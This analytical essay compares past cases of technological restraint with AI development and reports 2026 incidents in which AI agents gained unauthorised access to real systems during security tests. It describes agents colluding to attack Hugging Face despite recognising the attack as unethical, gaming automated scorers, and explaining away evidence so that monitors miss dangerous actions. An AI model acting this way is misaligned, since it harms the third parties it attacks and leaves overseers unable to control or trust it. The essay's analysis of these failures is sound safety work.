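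The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, eventually employing tens of thousands of people to work on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The convention provided no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise for years. President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, so without inspections, even a country that obeyed the convention may have been unable to reassure its rivals.

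The 1963 nuclear test ban covered only tests that the other countries had a good chance of detecting. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union secretly prepared a new series and resumed testing in September 1961 with two days' notice. The treaty the three countries signed two years later banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States had discovered the first Soviet bomb in 1949 from radioactive dust collected by aircraft. Underground tests were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, and the Americans wanted at least seven, so the treaty left underground tests out.

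All three governments largely kept this agreement. France and China, which had not signed, continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, but this did not lead the other three to resume. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout. It did much less to slow the arms race, because the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and conducted more tests after 1963 than before.

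The Montreal Protocol of 1987 comes closest to complete success. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. Member countries could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, and poorer members got extra time to switch and, later, money to help them do it. Every country eventually joined. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for years, but CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it expected to sell the replacements.

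In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising since about 2012. They used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell sharply soon afterwards. The protocol could survive a breach lasting several years because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount released.

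### The vaccine makers' promise

On 8 September 2020 the chief executives of nine companies developing Covid-19 vaccines promised not to seek approval until a large final (Phase 3) trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and worked. *Drugmakers, FDA try to build public confidence in COVID vaccine decisions* (Mezher, 2020) reports that the promise covered emergency authorisation as well as full approval. WHDH's *9 vaccine makers sign safety pledge in race for coronavirus vaccine* reports that President Trump had been hinting that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November, and that the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had said his agency might authorise one before the critical trials ended. For a few weeks, the companies were therefore promising more than the FDA clearly required.

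The nine companies that signed the pledge kept it. Pfizer was the first to apply for authorization in the United States, on 20 November, after its trial had produced strong results. According to Health Policy Watch's *Nine Biopharma Companies Sign Pledge*, the developers of the leading Russian vaccine and China's Sinovac had not signed. Russia had approved its vaccine in August before a Phase 3 trial, but none of the nine companies followed its example.

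This race had many competitors, but it is a limited model for AI because breaking the promise would have earned a company very little. Governments had ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, an application for approval would have been hard to keep secret, and a vaccine that people distrusted would have hurt every manufacturer. In October the FDA also asked companies to follow most trial participants for at least two months after their last dose, which made an application before the election practically impossible. The companies had promised to meet a high standard that already existed, they had to keep that promise for about ten weeks, and the regulator could reject their applications.

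### Giving up benefits that mostly go to other people

The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases closer to what people hope AI developers will do. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines such cases as those where somebody could have expected to benefit substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. Few of the cases above meet this definition. Nuclear utilities feared for their own businesses, and some biologists feared infecting themselves.

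AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines three possible cases of valuable technologies not being pursued. One is geoengineering by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in benefits by the middle of the century. Most climate scientists oppose research into it, and environmental groups have campaigned against particular experiments, so nobody has the evidence to show that it is safe.

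Another is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants up to ten times as expensive to build, according to AI Impacts. The last is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but the first Covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

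In each case, the people who could block the technology did not share in the profits. An ethics board gets blamed for approving a fatal trial but gets no credit for lives saved by a faster vaccine, so it has a strong incentive to be cautious. Public opinion also mattered, and opponents of nuclear power and challenge trials still cite disasters and scandals from decades ago. AI Impacts considers much of the resulting caution excessive, so these cases show that people can hold back a valuable technology, but not that they choose the right technologies to hold back.

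AI Impacts also gives the best reason to doubt its own examples, which is that even when a technology is very valuable, holding back is easier if nearly all of the value would go to others. Most of the benefit of geoengineering would go to the world at large, and an earlier vaccine would have saved lives without necessarily earning Pfizer much more money.

| Case | Who held back | Gain from breaking ranks | Could others tell? | What backed the restraint | Result |
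|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Biologists | Earlier publication | Yes, on publication | Colleagues, then the main funder | Held, with a breach of the rules in 1977 |
| Embryo editing, from 2015 | Biologists | Fame | Only after the births | Colleagues and weak national rules | Failed in 2018 |
| Nuclear operation, from 1979 | US utilities | Lower costs | Yes, through inspections | Insurer, regulator and other utilities | Mostly worked |
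| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | US chemical companies | A good name at little cost | Rarely | Peer pressure | No measurable benefit |
| Biological weapons, from 1975 | Governments | A secret weapon | Hardly | Complaints to the Security Council | Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear tests, from 1963 | US, Soviet Union, Britain | Better weapons | Yes, for the banned tests | The others could resume testing | Held, but testing moved underground |
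| CFCs, from 1987 | Governments and manufacturers | Sales of a cheap chemical | Yes, from air samples | Trade bans, aid and substitutes | Held, with one large breach |
| Covid vaccine pledge, 2020 | Nine companies | A few weeks' lead | Yes | Regulators and fear of public distrust | Held |
| Geoengineering | Governments | A cooler climate, shared with everyone | Yes, on a large scale | Scientists and campaigners | Held so far |
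| Covid challenge trials | Vaccine makers | Faster trials | Yes | Ethics boards and regulators | Held until vaccines existed |

### Whether only the easy cases succeeded

Nearly all the successes required little sacrifice. DuPont had other products, the vaccine makers gave up a few weeks at most, and the nuclear powers could keep testing underground. If people hold back only when they would sacrifice little, a list of successes will consist mostly of technologies that nobody badly wanted.

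Suppose there have been 100 dangerous technologies. Eighty offered little to anyone who built them, and people held back from 60 of those. The other 20 offered a great deal, and people held back from only two. Restraint would then have worked in 62% of all cases, but in only 10% of cases where the technology was very tempting. We can't estimate either percentage from the ten cases in the table, because they aren't a random sample.

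Some of the most tempting technologies went ahead despite warnings from experts. In 1949 a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman approved it three months later, partly for fear that the Soviet Union would build one anyway, and both countries had one by 1955. The history of leaded petrol may be closer to an AI company's situation. Its American manufacturer voluntarily suspended sales in 1925 after several refinery workers died of lead poisoning. After a short study, a government committee found no grounds for a ban. Sales resumed in 1926, and the fuel continued to poison people for decades.

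There is also some bias in the other direction, because a company that quietly drops a dangerous project leaves little trace. Historians probably miss some cases of restraint, possibly including expensive ones. But no case in the table involved private companies giving up a product that made up most of their business while rivals were free to sell it.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

AI has some of the features that helped before. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, fewer than the utilities that set up INPO. They need enormous data centres and specialised chips, which are easier to find than a vial of anthrax. As with the utilities, an accident at one company may also harm the others.

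Financial incentives favour restraint much less in AI than in these earlier cases. CFCs brought DuPont about 2% of its revenue, while Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models. AI developers have no obvious substitute to sell, unless safer AI turns out to be just as profitable. AI researchers also have far more money at stake than the biologists of 1974, most of whom worked at universities and owned no shares in a company that depended on the result.

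Whether anyone could see a breach depends on what is restricted. Everyone notices when a company releases a model, but training one, or using it inside the company to build the next, is harder to detect, like an underground nuclear test. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a dangerous AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. Just as the test ban moved testing underground, a rule that covered only released models could lead companies to keep their most capable systems private and continue much as before. Embedded evaluators would help, but they would have to notice a breach early. A report made after a company had lost control of a model would come too late, as He Jiankui's announcement did.

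Nobody yet has power over AI developers comparable to the NIH's control of funding or the NRC's authority to close a plant. The European Union can keep a model off its market, a power that resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. But no American law lets an agency halt a training run because it is unsafe, and AI companies do not need an insurer's approval to operate. If Washington creates the industry body that Hassabis proposed, its powers will matter more than its list of good practices. It could work like INPO if a regulator backed it, but it would be closer to the early Responsible Care if its members assessed themselves and faced no penalties.

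Agreements among today's leaders would also leave out some companies that could catch up. That is tolerable when outsiders do limited damage, as with French and Chinese nuclear tests, but one uncontrolled AI system might do far more harm than an extra nuclear test. INPO is having trouble with newcomers even after 46 years. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the other eight said it was "too early" to commit fully. Many of these companies have never built a reactor, and an industry consultant told Camacho that newcomers are more likely to see INPO as red tape.

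## Would careful practice be enough if everyone followed it?

People held back earlier technologies mostly when doing so required little sacrifice, so much depends on how much extra time and money it takes to build AI carefully. If it takes a few days or a few per cent of a budget, most developers will do it even under competitive pressure, but if it takes several years, few will unless a law makes them. Some danger may remain even if every developer is careful, because rivalry isn't the only reason things go wrong.

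### What careful development costs

Outsiders don't know how much of its computing power each leading company uses for safety, but they do know how much a few precautions require. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested filters designed to stop Anthropic's Claude from helping people make weapons. The filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computing needed to run it by 23.7%. In January 2026 Anthropic described a newer version that increased it by only about 1%, which gives a rival much less reason to skip the filter.

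Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists other trade-offs. In February the company threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to cheat. In April it froze changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. That spring it also paused most new product features and moved about 150 product engineers, equal to under 3% of its November workforce, to security, reliability and privacy.

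In the earlier example, a developer had 26 weeks to sell a new model before rivals matched it. A three-day delay would use up less than 2% of that time, and a one-month delay about 17%. A two-year delay would last four times as long as the 26 weeks.

But the smaller sacrifices don't gain much time. Lifland's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day rule while AI took over AI research, that would delay full automation of the research by about two weeks.

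Developers can therefore take most of the precautions they already know about without giving up too much. Waiting for an unsolved problem to be solved would set them back far more, and the accidents of 2026 give some idea of how much of the danger comes from such problems.

### Haste, mistakes and unsolved problems

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that their AI had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside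 their task.

Ending the race would directly prevent only the accidents that haste causes. This table lists what the companies and investigators have reported, sorted by type of cause.

| Developer | Signs of haste | Ordinary mistakes | Unsolved technical problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It resumed tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal system | Staff misjudged an early alert, and some test tasks were probably impossible | Training sometimes rewarded cheating |
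| Anthropic | It was making training environments faster than it could check them | A test that should have been offline had internet access | Models explained away evidence that their targets were real |
| Google | None reported | A fictional target shared its name with a real company | None, according to Google |
| Meta | None reported | The same testing firm's error | Little published |

A security alert on 27 June led OpenAI staff to the agents' unusual activity, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity connected with the Hugging Face attack until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. A more alert company could have prevented the attack even while competing with other developers.

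The cheating is harder to fix. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model may find a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI was studying it a decade ago and says it still occurs in every frontier language model. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

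OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. If that is right, removing impossible tasks and hiding the answers might prevent most such attacks. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If the investigators are right, a capable model may try to deceive whatever process scores it, and a developer can't train a model this way without scoring it.

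In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". After a longer study, Anthropic changed its mind and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers replayed part of the worst incident with clearer signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

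Anthropic's tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe, and the company could not find a single root cause. It had suspected that flawed training environments were partly responsible, which would make haste part of the explanation. But the biased reasoning did not become more common during training, so the model probably did not learn it directly from those environments.

Google says its own case was not misalignment. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Gemini stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies. That is reassuring, but Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in July and later revised it. Meta says its AI neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

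The five-developer example assumed that each developer's accidents were independent. But if every company adopts the same best practice, and perhaps hires the same testers, a flaw in that practice could affect all of them at once. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that one testing firm, Irregular, ran the tests behind Google's breaches and others at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

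Ordinary mistakes can also last a long time at a company known for caution. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that ended in April 2026. One of Anthropic's four unauthorised intrusions happened in January and went unnoticed for more than six months. Rep. Casar's office points out in a letter that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the breaches. In this case, OpenAI's openness made its rival more careful.

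These explanations are provisional. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and did not investigate the earlier incidents in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Without that access, investigators can't easily tell whether a developer trained a model badly because it rushed or because nobody knows how to train one well.

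### Whether serious accidents are normal

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful people are. He thought this happens when a system is both complex, so that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power.

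The AI accidents support part of his argument, because all of them happened during tests that developers run to make AI safer. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal service meant partly to reduce their direct contact with it.

Researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts describe flight operations on American aircraft carriers. The crews are young and change constantly, but they train all the time, watch each other's work and report their own errors. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck has a duty to halt operations if something looks wrong.

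In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to support the Berkeley group, but Sagan found a long series of close calls and judged Perrow's theory more convincing. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar base in Greenland. Its job was to check whether the base was still there if the military lost contact with it. If the crash had caused a nuclear explosion, the American military might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked the base.

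Both sides are difficult to prove wrong. Perrow could say that any organisation without accidents had been lucky so far, while the Berkeley researchers had picked organisations that were already successful. Perrow came to blame Bhopal and Chernobyl largely on leaders who hadn't tried very hard, so better practice could have prevented some of the worst disasters of his time.

The Hugging Face attack was complex but not tightly coupled. It took several days, and OpenAI got its first alert about two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. A carrier crew's habit of stopping first and investigating afterwards would probably have been enough. That is encouraging for current systems, but carrier crews repeat familiar operations thousands of times, while AI developers replace their models every few months. If AI does more of the research, people will also have less time to step in.

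There is good evidence that ordinary safeguards help. The instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems in its preliminary experiments. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

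One reason careful practice may not be enough is that a model can defeat several safeguards in the same way. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous actions get past all three. But if 2% of those actions come with an explanation that causes every monitor to miss them, about 2.1% get past, roughly 20 times as many. Anthropic found this kind of failure when it tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything in the environment as not real.

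### A year or two, or many years

If some of the danger comes from unsolved problems, slowing down helps only if researchers can solve them in the time gained. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making it very small would take many years. These views are closer than they look, because a risk can be greatly reduced without becoming very small.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and each year of safety work removes a fixed fraction of whatever risk remains.

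| Fraction removed each year | Risk after two years | Time to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 8.9% | 13 years |
| One half | 5% | 7.6 years |
| Two thirds | 2.2% | 4.8 years |

In the middle row, two years would cut the risk by three quarters, which is a great reduction, but making the risk very small would take more than seven years. Amodei also says the right choices can make the risks "very small", and this is the claim Lifland disputes. He wants developers to hold off building AI that could threaten humanity's existence until they know with high confidence how to build it safely.

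The two men also disagree about how quickly research can progress. Amodei compares doing alignment research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right that today's models are far more useful for this research, the slow progress of the past decade is a poor guide to the next two years. Lifland doesn't think researchers are that close to knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help, and he calls the companies' plans for using that help "nebulous".

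Each of them can cite recent results. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is fast progress for a few months. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for the real world. In August, the company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web.

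AI could shorten the wait by doing much of the research itself. Anthropic reports encouraging results from an experiment in which Claude devised ways to correct alignment failures. But the failures were narrower than those in Anthropic's products, and the researchers did not test whether the corrections would last through extensive further training.

A better test would be whether auditors can find a flaw that someone else has hidden. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. If teams kept succeeding as models became more capable, and their repairs lasted through later training, Lifland would have good reason to expect a shorter wait. If new models keep showing serious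 faults that their developers' tests missed, as happened in 2026, Amodei should expect a longer one.

Neither kind of evidence would fully settle the matter. Researchers can study today's models because a mistake is usually survivable, but they would have to decide whether a superintelligent system was safe before seeing one operate freely.

### When every product works as intended

Suppose researchers solved all these problems, so that no AI system cheated, escaped or helped anyone make a weapon. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could still lose control of their future. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI gets better and cheaper at these roles, each company or government has a reason to use it instead of people, and then has less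 reason to care what people want.

Losses in one area could cause losses in others. People who earn less have less money to influence politics, and a government that no longer needs their taxes can more easily ignore them. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. If AI companies paid most of the taxes instead, the government would have a strong incentive to look after those companies first.

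A developer's safety tests would not detect this, since every system would be doing what its owner asked. An agreement among developers to stop competing would not prevent it either, because the pressure would come from competition between the businesses and governments that use AI.

The best reply is that people don't have to be economically useful to keep power. Pensioners no longer work, but they vote, own property and receive incomes that governments rarely dare to cut. Norway's government remained accountable to voters after the country grew rich from oil. AI that truly served its users could also warn them if they were losing influence and help them organise to keep it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people. They may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the systems,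 and institutions that can change the arrangement.

Kulveit and colleagues could answer that giving each person good advice doesn't solve a collective action problem. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, even if everyone involved can see where this leads. Pensioners are a less comforting example than they seem, because they live in countries that still depend on people's work. Norway had a stable democracy before it found oil. To follow its example, people would have to settle who owns AI, who pays taxes on it and who can overrule it while governments and employers still need them.
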